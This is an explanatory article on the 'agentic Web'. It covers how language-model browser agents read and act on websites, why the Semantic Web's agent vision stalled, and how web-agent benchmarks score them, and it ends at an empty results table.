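# The agentic Web: software agents that read and act on websites, and the "Semantic Web++" idea

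## What is the agentic Web supposed to be?

The agentic Web is a name for a World Wide Web in which software agents, as well as people, routinely read pages, use services and deal with one another. These agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A user gives an agent a goal, and the agent searches, fills in forms, books or buys until it reaches the goal or gives up. Such agents already work on ordinary websites. People who build and study the Web disagree about whether this is a new phase of the Web or only a more capable browser.

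### Pages, browsers and APIs

When someone types an address into a browser, the browser looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a kind of address book, to get a server's numerical address. It then sends the server a request in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers share. According to MDN's *How the web works*, part of Mozilla's manual for web developers, the server replies with a status code (200 if the request succeeds, 404 if the page does not exist) and then the files that make up the page.

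The main file is HTML, which is text with tags that mark headings, links, and buttons. The browser turns the HTML into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM), works out where each element belongs on the screen, and paints it. MDN's *Populating the page* explains that the browser also builds an accessibility tree, a simplified version of the DOM that gives screen readers the roles and labels of elements. Most people see only the painted page, but an agent can work from the DOM, the accessibility tree, or a picture of the page.

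HTTP handles each request independently, so sites use cookies, small pieces of data that the browser stores and sends back, to recognise a visitor who has logged in. An agent that shares someone's cookies can therefore act on a site as that person.

Engineers called the browser a "user agent" long before language models existed. MDN's *Overview of HTTP* uses the term for any tool that acts on behalf of the user, usually a browser but sometimes a robot that crawls pages for a search engine. *User Agents* (2026), a note from the architecture group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a Web standards body, gives user agents three duties: protection, honesty and loyalty. If the user's interests conflict with another party's, the user comes first. Browsers apply this principle when they block trackers or reduce a cluttered page to its text. In the essay *Putting the agent in user agent*, Robin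 Berjon argues that browsers barely earn the name, because almost all the intelligence in a browser engine goes into carrying out instructions from the server.

A site can offer what it has through pages or through an API (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to call another. A clinic's booking page might show free appointments as green boxes in a calendar, with a photograph of the therapist and a notice about parking. Its API would accept a request for free appointments between two dates and return only a list of times, names and prices. The choice also determines who controls the presentation. In *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork about a lawsuit over shopping agents, Eric Rescorla points out that a shop that serves pages chooses which products come first and which ones it features, whereas a shop with a full API leaves those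 choices to whoever writes the program that calls it. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) observe in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that most websites have no API complete enough for an agent to do everything a visitor can do.

Browsers also enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code from one website from reading another website's data. For example, a clinic's page can display an insurer's logo, but its code cannot read what the insurer's site shows to a logged-in patient. The web.dev article *Same-origin policy* defines an origin as the combination of protocol, host name and port.

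### The loop that makes a program an agent

Piet and colleagues define agents as autonomous systems that use language models to turn what a user wants into actions. They express the usual design for Web agents in a few lines of code. The program observes the page, then gives the model the goal, the history so far and the new observation. The model returns an action. The program executes it, adds the step to the history, and starts again. Engineers call this pattern ReAct, short for reasoning and acting.

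*From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) describes a simple agent for WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites for testing agents. At each step, the model receives the current page's accessibility tree and address, the user's instruction, and the previous action. It can then click, type, scroll, go to another address, or stop with an answer. The loop ends when the model stops or reaches its step limit.

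The model only produces text. Other software, called the harness, has to turn that text into a click and show the model the result, so an agent can choose the right action and still fail. *WebFovea* (2026), which presents an agent that works from screenshots, identifies four ways this exchange can fail at each step: the harness may misread the model's output, the click may land on the wrong thing, the model may get no report of what happened, or the part of the page it needs may be out of view.

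*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) distinguishes browsers with a built-in agent, such as Perplexity's Comet, from tools such as Browser Use that control an ordinary browser from outside. Chrome and Edge are also adding agent features.

### Booking a physiotherapist

Suppose a doctor tells a patient with a bad knee to see a physiotherapist. The patient wants an appointment within the next two weeks, after 5 p.m., at a clinic their insurer covers and no more than half an hour from home.

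Without an agent, the patient searches for nearby clinics and opens four in tabs. One has no evening hours. The second says on its "Insurance" page that it works with most major insurers, so the patient logs in to the insurer's site and finds the clinic in its directory. The clinic's booking calendar offers "initial assessment" and "follow-up", and the patient picks the assessment because the problem is new. Thursday at 17:40 is free. The patient checks a personal calendar, enters a name, date of birth and policy number, reads that a late cancellation costs 40 euros, and presses "Confirm". This takes perhaps twenty minutes, and most of the work is copying facts between sites and making judgements too small to write down.

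With a browser agent, the patient types the request in a sentence or two. The agent runs the same search, opens the same pages and goes through the loop on each one, reading the opening hours, finding the insurance page, following the link to the insurer, and so on. If it shares the patient's browser session, it reaches the insurer's directory as the logged-in patient. The clinics have changed nothing on their sites, but the model now has to make the small judgements. It has to recognise that "most major insurers" does not confirm that a clinic takes the patient's insurance, that a new complaint calls for an assessment, and that it may need to ask about a cancellation fee before booking. In most such products the model also runs on its maker's servers, so, as Educated Guesswork points out, most of what the harness reads on those pages goes to that company.

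Alternatively, the clinic might publish one function for finding free appointments and another for booking them, using a standard such as MCP or the proposed browser interface WebMCP. The agent would then call these functions instead of looking for a green box. Or the clinic might have its own agent, which would negotiate the time, and perhaps the price, with the patient's agent. People call all of these arrangements the "agentic Web", which is one reason arguments about it become confused.

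### A new Web or a new browser

The fullest definition comes from Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Web*. They describe an internet "ecosystem" in which autonomous agents act as intermediaries, persistently planning, coordinating and carrying out tasks for a goal. Sites and services are open to these agents, which continually interact with one another. People still use the Web directly too. Yang and colleagues call the agents "mid users", which do the navigating and processing for end users who are still human.

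They sort what such a Web requires into three dimensions, each of which builds on the one before:

- Intelligence is what an agent has to manage by itself. It must understand a page in the context of the task, plan over many steps, notice its own failures and learn from feedback.
- Interaction is how agents find services at the moment they need them, call tools and coordinate with other agents. Protocols such as MCP belong here.
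- Economics is how agents create and exchange value. In the version Yang and colleagues foresee, agents buy from and sell to one another, and services compete for an agent's selection as they once competed for a person's click.

They also set three conditions for building it. Agents must be able to start and finish complex tasks on their own, web resources must be accessible through standardised, machine-readable interfaces, and value must pass directly between agents as well as between people and systems.

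The browser agent that books the physiotherapist may meet the condition on independence, but the clinic offers no machine-readable interface and no value passes between agents. Read strictly, the definition excludes most of what browser agents do. Yang and colleagues do not seem to want that result, since they include a role for agents that use interfaces made for people and give as an example the ChatGPT agent of July 2025, which could shop for ingredients and book reservations. Their definition is best read as describing a future Web, with present-day agents as evidence that the Web has begun to develop in that direction.

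Others go further. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, calls agents "a new kind of visitor to the web". Its *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, argues that sites must become readable, discoverable, callable and payable for agents. Cloudflare sells tools for each of these, so it has a financial interest in this argument. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), an academic paper, argues that the Web's architecture has to change and that better agents alone will not be enough. *The Agentic Web*, a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, focuses on internet-scale collectives of agents that discover and adapt to one another, rather than on single agents using websites. Its organisers say that no shared benchmarks for such collectives exist yet.

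Rescorla makes the much narrower claim that agentic browsing is "just another browser feature". The agent uses the same links, buttons and forms as a person, the requests come from the user's own machine, and the site need not provide anything new. Browsers have always let people change what a site serves them, by blocking advertisements, translating the text or reading it aloud, and an agent that ignores the sponsored results and ranks the rest to the user's taste does the same. The W3C note fits this view, since it counts generative AI systems as user agents when they navigate or act on websites for someone.

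Mark Nottingham argues in *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story* (April 2026) that AI agents lack the settled role that lets people trust a browser to some extent. Standards bodies negotiated in the open what a browser lets a site do, several competing browsers implement the result, and every user gets the same terms. Nobody has agreed on comparable rules for agents, which do a browser's job and a good deal more, so neither the user nor the site knows quite what an agent will do with the data it collects. The W3C note of October 2026 begins to fill this gap by listing the duties of user agents and including AI systems among them. But W3C does not formally endorse notes of this kind, and standards have yet to incorporate the duties.

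### Four tests for a new phase

Commentators announce new phases of the Web fairly often, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as one. Four tests seem fair: who reads, who acts, what sites publish, and who pays. The table uses them to compare two earlier shifts, based on the history in Yang and colleagues, with what a full agentic Web would involve.

| Test | From static pages to user-written content | Mobile use | A full agentic Web |
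|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads? | People | People, in shorter sessions on smaller screens | Agents, on behalf of people |
| Who acts? | People, who now write as well as read | People, though algorithms choose more of what they see | Agents, on a person's instruction |
| What do sites publish? | Pages with text from users as well as institutions | Personalised feeds and apps, as well as pages | Data and functions that programs can use |
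| Who pays? | Mainly advertisers, for clicks on search results | Advertisers in feeds and apps, and shoppers | Perhaps agents, through fees per use, or sellers who want agents to choose them |

Neither of the earlier shifts passes all four. User-written content changed where the material came from, and there was so much of it that sites moved from search towards recommendation. Phones sped up that move, and advertising moved with it. Yang and colleagues treat the two shifts as a single "Mobile Web Era", and they acknowledge that users still had to open the apps, copy the data and make the decisions. If agents took over the reading and acting for a large share of visits, that would be a deeper change than either shift, even if sites kept publishing the same pages and advertisers kept paying for them.

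On an agentic Web, software would read pages in place of a person's visit. Who reads is not a sufficient test by itself, because search-engine crawlers have read the Web for decades without anyone calling it a new Web. Their reading ordinarily leads a person to the page.

The test of what sites publish has the longest history. In 2001 a *Scientific American* article set out the Semantic Web, a plan for publishing data with formally defined meaning so that programs could use it. The article opened with an errand much like the patient's. In the version retold in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Revitalizing the Semantic Web*, a woman in a doctor's office has her software agent check providers against an insurance plan, reconcile two calendars and make the appointment. Hogan, Lassila and Hendler argue in *Unrethinking the Semantic Web* that the vision is as relevant now as it was 25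 years ago. "Semantic Web++" is an informal label, with no settled definition, for pursuing that aim with language-model agents and with descriptions of what a site can do as well as the information it contains.

Yang and colleagues make machine-readable interfaces a condition of the agentic Web, but agents might not need them. Agents could take over much of the reading and acting while clinics keep their current booking pages, or they could stay unreliable until clinics publish machine-readable ones. Whether the Web changes in kind when agents use it is therefore a separate question from whether that change requires machine-readable meaning.

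## Why did the Semantic Web not produce working agents?

In *The Semantic Web*, Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila (2001) used the errand from the doctor's office to show readers of *Scientific American* what their plan would make possible. Tim Berners-Lee had invented the Web about a decade earlier. James Hendler and Ora Lassila had researched intelligent agents and ways to represent knowledge in computers.

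Lucy and Pete's mother needs to see a specialist and then have a series of physical therapy sessions. Lucy's agent gets the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent, looks for well-rated providers within 20 miles of the mother's home that her insurance covers, and draws up a plan. Pete dislikes the plan because the hospital is across town and he would be driving back in rush hour. His own agent repeats the search with stricter preferences, using data from Lucy's agent, and finds a closer clinic. It warns him that he must move some minor appointments and that the insurer's list doesn't include this clinic under physical therapists. The agent has confirmed by other means that the insurance covers the clinic, and offers to explain how.

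The magazine's illustration, whose steps appear on the university web page *Software Agents*, added a paid service that finds providers. Lucy's agent negotiates with the service and agrees on a fee, and the service sends its own agents to read insurers' lists and clinics' sites.

Berners-Lee and colleagues thought these agents would not need anything like the artificial intelligence of science fiction, because web pages would carry hidden labels that any program could read. The clinic's page would label which days a doctor works there, what kind of dates the booking script accepts, and that the script returns appointment times. An office manager with no training in computer science would add the labels with off-the-shelf software. Everyone who published information therefore had to make its meaning explicit, including the doctor, the insurer, the rating services and every clinic in the area.

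### Three statements and a rule

The labels were to use the Resource Description Framework (RDF), which states facts as subject, predicate and object. A clinic that stays open late on Thursdays might publish three such statements:

```
NorthStreetClinic   isA                PhysiotherapyClinic
NorthStreetClinic   hasOpeningPeriod   ThursdayHours
ThursdayHours       closesAt           20:00
```

In real RDF, every name here except the time would be a URI, an identifier that usually looks like a web address. Two sites that use the same URI for "closesAt" are referring to the same property. The 2001 article showed why precise identifiers matter with the example of a clown service that delivers balloons to a company's customers. The service copies addresses from the company's database, but these are billing addresses, some of them post office boxes, so clowns are sent to post offices instead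 of to customers. Separate identifiers for street and billing addresses would prevent the mistake.

An ontology formally defines the classes and relations in a domain, and it can come with rules. Suppose a physiotherapists' association publishes this one:

*If X is a physiotherapy clinic, and X has an opening period P, and P closes later than 17:00, then X is an evening clinic.*

A reasoner, a program that applies such rules mechanically, puts NorthStreetClinic in place of X and ThursdayHours in place of P. It checks that 20:00 is later than 17:00 and adds a fourth statement: NorthStreetClinic isA EveningClinic. Nobody at the clinic wrote that statement, but an agent looking for evening clinics will now find the clinic, even if the word "evening" appears nowhere on its site. If the insurer's directory lists the same kind of business as a "physical therapy practice", someone can publish a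 statement that the two classes are equivalent, and the rule will cover the insurer's entries too.

OWL, the W3C's language for ontologies, makes an open-world assumption, under which a missing statement is unknown rather than false. If a clinic publishes no Saturday hours, a reasoner cannot conclude that it is closed on Saturdays. Most people who build databases assume that a missing statement is false. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, list this mismatch and OWL's complexity among the reasons why few developers adopted the more logic-based parts of the Semantic Web.

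### From facts to bookings

An agent that knows a clinic opens late still needs a way to book an appointment. Two lines of research tried to provide one, the first by standardising the messages agents could exchange and the second by describing services formally.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) published its first agent communication language in 1997. Every message has a label for its purpose, such as "request", "inform", "propose" or "refuse", along with a sender, a receiver, content and a reference to the ontology that defines the content's terms. Lucy's agent could ask for proposals for Thursday, the clinic's agent could propose 17:40, and Lucy's agent could accept. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen explain that if the content is in RDF or OWL, a stranger's agent can interpret both the fact being sent and the purpose of sending it.

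FIPA defined these purposes in a logic of beliefs and intentions. An agent may "inform" another of something only if it believes it and does not think the other already knows it. This is precise, but the agent researcher Munindar Singh pointed out in 1998 that an outsider cannot inspect what another company's program believes, and so cannot tell whether the program obeys the standard.

Semantic Web Services described the service instead of the conversation. The best-known language, OWL-S, began as DAML-S, part of a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its purpose, according to *Toward Behavioral Intelligence in the Semantic Web*, was to let people and agents find and call web services automatically. An OWL-S description has a profile of what the service does, a model of the steps for using it, and a "grounding" that turns the abstract inputs and outputs into actual messages.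 At its centre are inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. For the clinic's booking service they might be, in plain words:

- Inputs: a chosen time, the patient's name and date of birth, and a policy number.
- Output: a confirmation number.
- Preconditions: the time is still free, and the insurer covers treatment at this clinic.
- Effects: the patient has an appointment, nobody else can take that time, and a late cancellation costs 40 euros.

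An agent can work backwards from this. Its goal is an appointment for the patient, so it looks for a service with that effect. It cannot confirm one of the preconditions, the insurer's cover, so it looks for another service whose output shows whether the insurer covers the patient. It then calls that service first and the booking service second. A European counterpart, the Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO), described the user's goal as formally as the service and added "mediators" to translate between them when their vocabularies differed.

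As a simpler first step, Hendler (2001) suggested in *Agents and the Semantic Web* that the owner of an online shop publish a map of the site's sequence of forms and the links between them. An agent could read the map and work out in advance whether it had all the information needed to reach the last page.

All these methods needed other people to publish descriptions, and somebody still had to build the agents. According to *Agents* (2001), a slide from DARPA's DAML programme, the programme was developing content for agents and "not (necessarily) agents themselves".

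### A boom in papers

Expectations for software agents were already high before the Semantic Web. In 1996 the agent researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that companies that ignored agents might be committing commercial suicide. By 1999 Nwana and Ndumu had conceded in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* that the expectations were too high, but research kept growing.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen tried to measure this growth and what followed. They counted Google Scholar results for "Software Agents" in five-year periods and used the Google Books Ngram Viewer to see how often the phrase occurs in English-language books. The book figures below are rescaled so that the peak is 100.

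| Period | Google Scholar results | Frequency in books |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 463 | 11 |
| 1995–1999 | 6,320 | 67 |
| 2000–2004 | 15,700 | 100 |
| 2005–2009 | 16,700 | 89 |
| 2010–2014 | 16,300 | 56 |
| 2015–2019 | 15,400 | 44 |
| 2020–2024 | 13,700 | 49 |

Both columns show a clear rise, but the fall shows mainly in books, where the phrase lost more than half its frequency. Scholar results dropped by only 18 per cent from their peak. The book figure is a share of all words and the Scholar figure is a raw count, so if academic publishing as a whole grew, the phrase's share of it could have fallen by more than 18 per cent. "Semantic Web" itself peaked in books between 2005 and 2010.

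Pitkäranta and Hyvönen warn that Google Scholar counts include duplicates and papers that mention a phrase only in passing, and that the counts change as Google re-indexes. Their own yearly chart shows about 5,230 results for "Software Agents" around 2005 and a slight decline afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with their total of 16,700 for 2005 to 2009. The counts are good evidence that a boom happened, but weaker evidence of how far it faded. The two authors also compared sixteen published charts of the history of AI, scoring each from +10 at its warmest point to −10 at its coldest. The charts generally show 1995 to 2010 as an "AI winter", and none marks the Semantic Web or software agents as a boom.

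Working products were scarce even at the height of the research. In *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, Hendler (2007) complained that there was much research and talk but few real implementations. *A Decade in Hindsight* (Ciortea, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) reports that he thought most ideas in the original Semantic Web article, except agents, were already spreading on the Web. According to *Intelligent Software Web Agents* (2021), he also thought the infrastructure for agents to communicate was available.

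McBurney and Luck (2007), in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!*, replied that agent technologies were everywhere, but that the most compelling uses were between businesses, where consumers would not see them. How far this answers Hendler depends on what counts as an agent. Ladd (2007), in *I’m Squinting… But No Agents So Far*, wanted a program that takes a set of rules, seeks out data to satisfy them, reasons about the world and pursues its goal for a long time without direct human control. Two companies that connect their ordering systems in advance may well be using agent technology, but they do not have an agent like Lucy's, which could deal with a clinic it had never connected to before.

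### Why schema.org spread

The Semantic Web's machine-readable data did better than its agents. *A New Look at the Semantic Web*, which Hendler co-wrote for Communications of the ACM, reported that over 2.5 billion web pages used schema.org markup by 2016. The schema.org project's own figures for 2024 put its use at more than 45 million web domains and more than 450 billion marked-up objects.

Schema.org is a shared vocabulary for describing things such as products, recipes, events and businesses. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched it in 2011, and the Russian search company Yandex joined later that year. Sites usually embed it as JSON-LD, a format that became a W3C standard in 2014. The clinic's hours, for example, become a line such as `"openingHours": "Th 09:00-20:00"` in a block of text that visitors never see. JSON-LD is also a way of writing RDF, so millions of site owners have published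 RDF without knowing it, and a program can turn each block into statements made up of a subject, predicate and object.

Website owners added markup because it could improve how their pages appeared in search results. In 2009, Google began using markup to show details such as star ratings, prices or cooking times under links. A restaurant that added the right labels could stand out from its neighbours within weeks. Publishing RDF for its own sake brought no such immediate benefit, because its value depended on programs that did not yet exist and data that other people had not yet published. Markup was also easier to adopt because one vocabulary served several search engines, and publishing software could generate it from fields that an owner had already filled in.

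Because search engines rewarded facts they could display, site owners described their products and opening hours far more often than the preconditions and effects of a booking. Few of the billions of marked-up pages give an agent anything like the OWL-S description of the clinic.

Other parts of the programme survived where an organisation had its own reason to maintain them. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others built knowledge graphs, large stores of linked facts about people, places and things, to improve search, advertising and digital assistants. In 2016 these held hundreds of millions of entities, and in 2020 Google said its own held five billion. Wikidata, a free knowledge base that volunteers and their software edit, has more than 100 million entries and publishes them as RDF. The World Health Organization built the latest version of its international classification of diseases,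 in force since 2022, as an ontology.

In a shorter version of their paper (*Semantic Web*, 2025), Pitkäranta and Hyvönen write that researchers began with elaborate ontologies, moved to simpler linked data, and then combined the two in knowledge graphs, often dropping the name "Semantic Web" along the way. Hendler's slogan for the simpler approach, "A little semantics goes a long way," dates back to the 1990s.

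### Testing the explanations

Few ordinary sites published RDF in the 2000s. Billions of pages carried schema.org markup a few years after its launch, but general-purpose agents still did not appear. An explanation of the failure has to account for both facts. Verborgh (2015), in *Fostering intelligence by enabling it*, looked back over nearly fifteen years and found no agents and no sign that any would appear soon.

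Somebody has to write the Semantic Web's labels and keep them current. Cory Doctorow's essay *Metacrap* (2001) listed seven obstacles to reliable metadata, meaning data that describes other data, including laziness. Even on eBay, where a misspelt listing could cost a seller money, Doctorow found people advertising "Plam Pilots". Hendler wanted markup to be a by-product of software that people already used. He also described a chicken-and-egg problem in which nobody would label pages without useful tools and nobody would build tools without labelled pages. He nevertheless predicted that virtually every company, university and government agency would want ontological content within a few years.

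Schema.org comes close to a natural experiment on this point. Labelling pages took broadly similar work, but publishers now had a reward for doing it, and they began adding labels. Schema.org was also simpler than most ontologies, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the effort had deterred publishers mainly because they gained almost nothing from it. This explains the missing data well, but not why working agents were still missing after the data arrived.

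Doctorow also argued that no scheme of description is neutral and that there is always more than one reasonable way to describe a thing. Stephen Downes of Canada's National Research Council made a similar objection about businesses in a 2007 blog post, which Jack Action relayed to the technology forum Slashdot in *Why the Semantic Web Will Fail*. Downes predicted that businesses would never agree on standards, adopt a common vocabulary or reliably open their APIs to everyone.

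This prediction was too pessimistic about vocabulary, since rival search companies did agree on one. It was much more accurate about APIs. Verborgh noted that speakers at API conferences liked to celebrate having more than 12,000 of them, though for an agent this meant 12,000 different ways of interacting. Most of these interfaces also gave a program no links or controls to show what it could do next. Ciortea and colleagues add that the Web flourished anyway because companies had developers connect the APIs by hand, which was cheap enough for long enough that agents had few practical uses. Disagreement therefore did more harm to the Semantic Web's plans for actions than to its plans for facts.

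People lie, as Doctorow put it, and hidden labels make lying easy, because a clinic's visitors will not notice if its markup exaggerates. Berners-Lee and colleagues foresaw some of this in their 2001 article, and proposed that agents check digital signatures and ask for proofs of surprising claims. But a signature establishes who made a claim, not whether it is true. Search engines use a cruder remedy. Google requires markup to match what visitors can see on the page, and can remove the richer display from sites that cheat. This works tolerably well because one powerful company enforces the rules, but in the decentralised Web of the 2001 article, Lucy's agent would have had no such enforcer to rely on.

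Clay Shirky's 2003 essay *The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview* attacked the Semantic Web's reliance on deduction. In its example, Shirky lives in Brooklyn and people who live in Brooklyn speak with a Brooklyn accent, so a reasoner would wrongly conclude that Shirky has the accent. The second statement is a loose generalisation of the kind people make all the time, and deduction cannot handle it. The rule about evening clinics has the same weakness. If a clinic closes at 20:00 but keeps the last two hours for group classes, the conclusion that it is an evening clinic is formally correct but useless to a patient with a bad knee.

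Later practice mostly supports Shirky's view of deduction. The 2016 article in Communications of the ACM reports that developers made little use of the formal semantics in the standards and instead worked with many overlapping, sometimes contradictory ontologies. But most of what survived never depended on long chains of deduction. For example, a search engine only has to read Thursday's closing time to display it.

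One explanation is that the Semantic Web's standards were still immature. In *The Semantic Web Revisited* (2006), Shadbolt, Berners-Lee and Hall accepted that large-scale agents had not arrived but denied that this amounted to failure. They argued that agents could flourish only once the standards were well established, and that the standards were making steady progress. They also cited scientists' use of ontologies as an early sign of success, comparing it to CERN physicists' use of the original Web before everyone else. This was a fair reply in 2006, when the ontology language OWL was two years old, but later events only partly supported it. Biomedical ontologies remained in use, but they did not spread from laboratories to the general public as the Web had. The main standards were complete before 2010, yet working agents took more than another decade to arrive.

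Pitkäranta and Hyvönen give most weight to the limits of the agents themselves, which relied on logic and hand-written rules, without the language processing and deep learning that came later. A rule-based agent could read "closes at 20:00" from a label, but it needed a specific rule to work out that a new knee problem calls for an "initial assessment" and not a "follow-up". It failed in any case that nobody had foreseen and written a rule for.

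This explanation also shows why the other problems did so much damage. An agent that understands only what publishers have labelled cannot deal with unlabelled pages, mismatched terms or careless entries. Weak agents therefore needed nearly complete data, but publishers would not supply it without a benefit, and the benefit was supposed to come from working agents. Search engines got data without agents by rewarding publishers for it directly. Agents built on language models could work without such data, using sites that had never published a description of what their services required or did.

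## How do agents use websites built for people, and how well?

The physiotherapy clinic has published nothing designed for programs, so a browser agent has to book through the same form patients use, one pass of the loop at a time.

### One step on a booking form

Suppose the agent has confirmed the patient's insurance cover and opened the clinic's form. The harness could send the model the page's HTML, but HTML is wordy. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, gives the example of a single text box that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two lines in the accessibility tree. Many harnesses therefore send the tree, with a number for each element. Part of the clinic's tree might look like this:

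```
ref=12 heading  "Book an appointment"
ref=13 combobox "Type of visit" value="Follow-up"
ref=14 button   "Thursday 17:20"
ref=15 button   "Thursday 17:40"
ref=16 textbox  "Policy number" required
ref=17 button   "Continue"
```

The model also receives the patient's request and a record of the steps so far. Thursday at 17:40 suits the patient, but the form is set to "Follow-up" and the knee problem is new. The model therefore changes the type of visit first:

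```
select_option(ref=13, values=["Initial assessment"])
```

The harness keeps a list that links each number to an element in the DOM. It looks up 13 and changes the menu, much as a person would with a mouse. If an assessment takes longer than a follow-up, the clinic's script may then remove some times and redraw the others. The harness waits for the page to stop changing and sends the model a new tree. The model can check that the menu now reads "Initial assessment" and look for 17:40 again.

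An agent that skipped this check and clicked number 15 might book the wrong time, because 15 could now belong to another button. Vardanyan, whose company FillApp makes a browser agent, guards against this by giving each capture of the page a version number. The harness rejects any click that refers to an old version.

Checking after every action takes time, so Vardanyan's agent can also send several actions together. On a form with 28 fields, this cut the time from 245 seconds to 105. This is safe for fields that don't affect each other, such as name and date of birth, but not when choosing a type of visit changes the available times.

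The record of earlier steps also has to stay short. One tree can take up 10,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so 20 trees of that size would take up 200,000. Vardanyan's harness keeps the newest tree and brief notes on the earlier steps. If the model reads the policy number on the insurer's site but leaves it out of its notes, it no longer has the number when it reaches the clinic's form.

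### What each view of the page leaves out

The DOM is the most complete text version of a page, but the useful labels and controls sit among layers of layout code. It also contains text that visitors can't see, which attackers exploit. But Google Sheets and Figma draw much of their content on a canvas, which the browser treats as one picture, so the DOM has no separate entry for each cell or shape.

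The quality of an accessibility tree depends on how well the page is labelled. Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons on date pickers and menus even in well-known form builders. The tree also leaves out colour and position. If the clinic marks free appointments only by colouring them green, free and taken times can look identical in the tree. When a dialog opens on top of the form, the tree may still list the buttons underneath as if a person could click them.

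A screenshot preserves colours, drawings and dialogs, but it usually covers only the visible part of the page and doesn't show the options in a closed menu. The model also has to give the position of its target precisely enough for the harness to click on it, and in a typical date picker each day is a square about 24 pixels wide. In October 2025, Vardanyan tested the agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, and it often picked the wrong day and sometimes spent several minutes on one calendar. Some harnesses draw numbered boxes on the screenshot so that the model can name a number instead of a position, but on a calendar the numbers cover the dates.

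Newer models find small targets much more reliably. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can locate a control on a crowded professional screen. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 92.7 per cent. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9 per cent.

Some agents read only cleaned-up text. This works for research, but Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *WEB$HELL* that the text often omits the buttons and fields needed to act. Vardanyan recommends working mainly from the tree and taking a screenshot when the tree is missing something.

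### How testers decide whether an agent succeeded

WebArena, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests agents on 812 tasks using copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. Because testers run the copies themselves, they can look in a site's database after a task. Programs check the result, for example by looking for the right item in the shopping cart, or compare the agent's answer with a reference answer. Every agent gets the same pages, but the copies leave out much of what makes the live Web difficult, such as bot checks and layouts that change without notice.

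Testers cannot inspect a live site's database, so a person or a language model judges success from a record of the agent's run. *WAREX* (2025) gives this as the reason WebVoyager, an early live benchmark, uses a model as judge. Online-Mind2Web, which sets 300 tasks on 136 live sites, has separate rankings for human and automatic judging, according to its maintainers, the OSU NLP research group at Ohio State University.

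An agent's score depends a good deal on whether people or an automatic judge assess it. Steel, which collects published scores, lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use at 69.0 per cent with human judges and 57.3 per cent with the automatic judge, and Claude 4.0 at 61.0 and 47.7 per cent.

Automatic checks on copied sites make mistakes too. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3 per cent of those verdicts were wrong. In one WebArena task, the agent listed the correct five books but the checker rejected the answer. Other tasks were impossible because a search engine had shut down or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, blocked the agent. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their audit doesn't measure how often benchmarks credit agents with things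 they didn't do. WebArena-Verified is meant to reduce such errors in WebArena. Its makers audited the tasks and reference answers and wrote stricter checking programs, as described in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026).

Scores also depend on the harness. In *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 30.3 per cent of tasks in a simple research harness and 48.0 per cent in OpenCode, a coding agent with browser tools. The two setups differed in several ways, so the gap can't be attributed to any one feature of the harness.

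### From 14 per cent to nearly everything, on some tests

The best agent in the 2023 WebArena paper finished about 14 per cent of the tasks. People finished about 78 per cent, a figure that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists two agents above 70 per cent, OpAgent with Gemini 3 Pro and *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) with GPT-5.

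Progress on live sites was harder to judge. Developers reported high scores on WebVoyager, including 89.1 per cent for Browser Use. In 2025 Xue, Qi and colleagues tested leading agents on their new benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, and found much lower success rates. Apart from OpenAI's Operator, many recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. SeeAct also led independent tests by Princeton HAL, a project that compares agents. With GPT-5 it finished 42.3 per cent of the tasks, while Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 finished 40.0 per cent at about nine times the cost.

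A year later, several agents had come close to the maximum score on the same benchmark. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*, which reproduces the ranking by human judges, lists two commercial agents, Hark's Handoff and Yutori's Navigator, above 97 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 92.8 per cent, according to AIgazine. But Careerflow lists ACT-2, another agent built on GPT-5.4, at 57.3 per cent overall and only 35.1 per cent on tasks that take a person eleven or more steps.

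Newer benchmarks are harder. Kerboua and colleagues set 300 tasks on 20 applications modelled on services such as Slack, Google Flights and Airbnb. An agent must meet every criterion for a task within 50 actions. GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the highest score, 62.3 per cent. The best score on communication tasks was 81.8 per cent, but the best on travel tasks, the group closest to booking an appointment, was only 57.7 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 finished 65.7 per cent of single-site tasks but only 55.2 per cent of those that involved two or more sites.

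*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, tests much longer jobs across websites and desktop programs. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old report, and a new email changes the task partway through. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 20.6 per cent of the tasks but earned 54.8 per cent of the available points.

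The table brings these results together with two later ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score on OSWorld 2.1, an updated version.

| Benchmark | Agent or model | Score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
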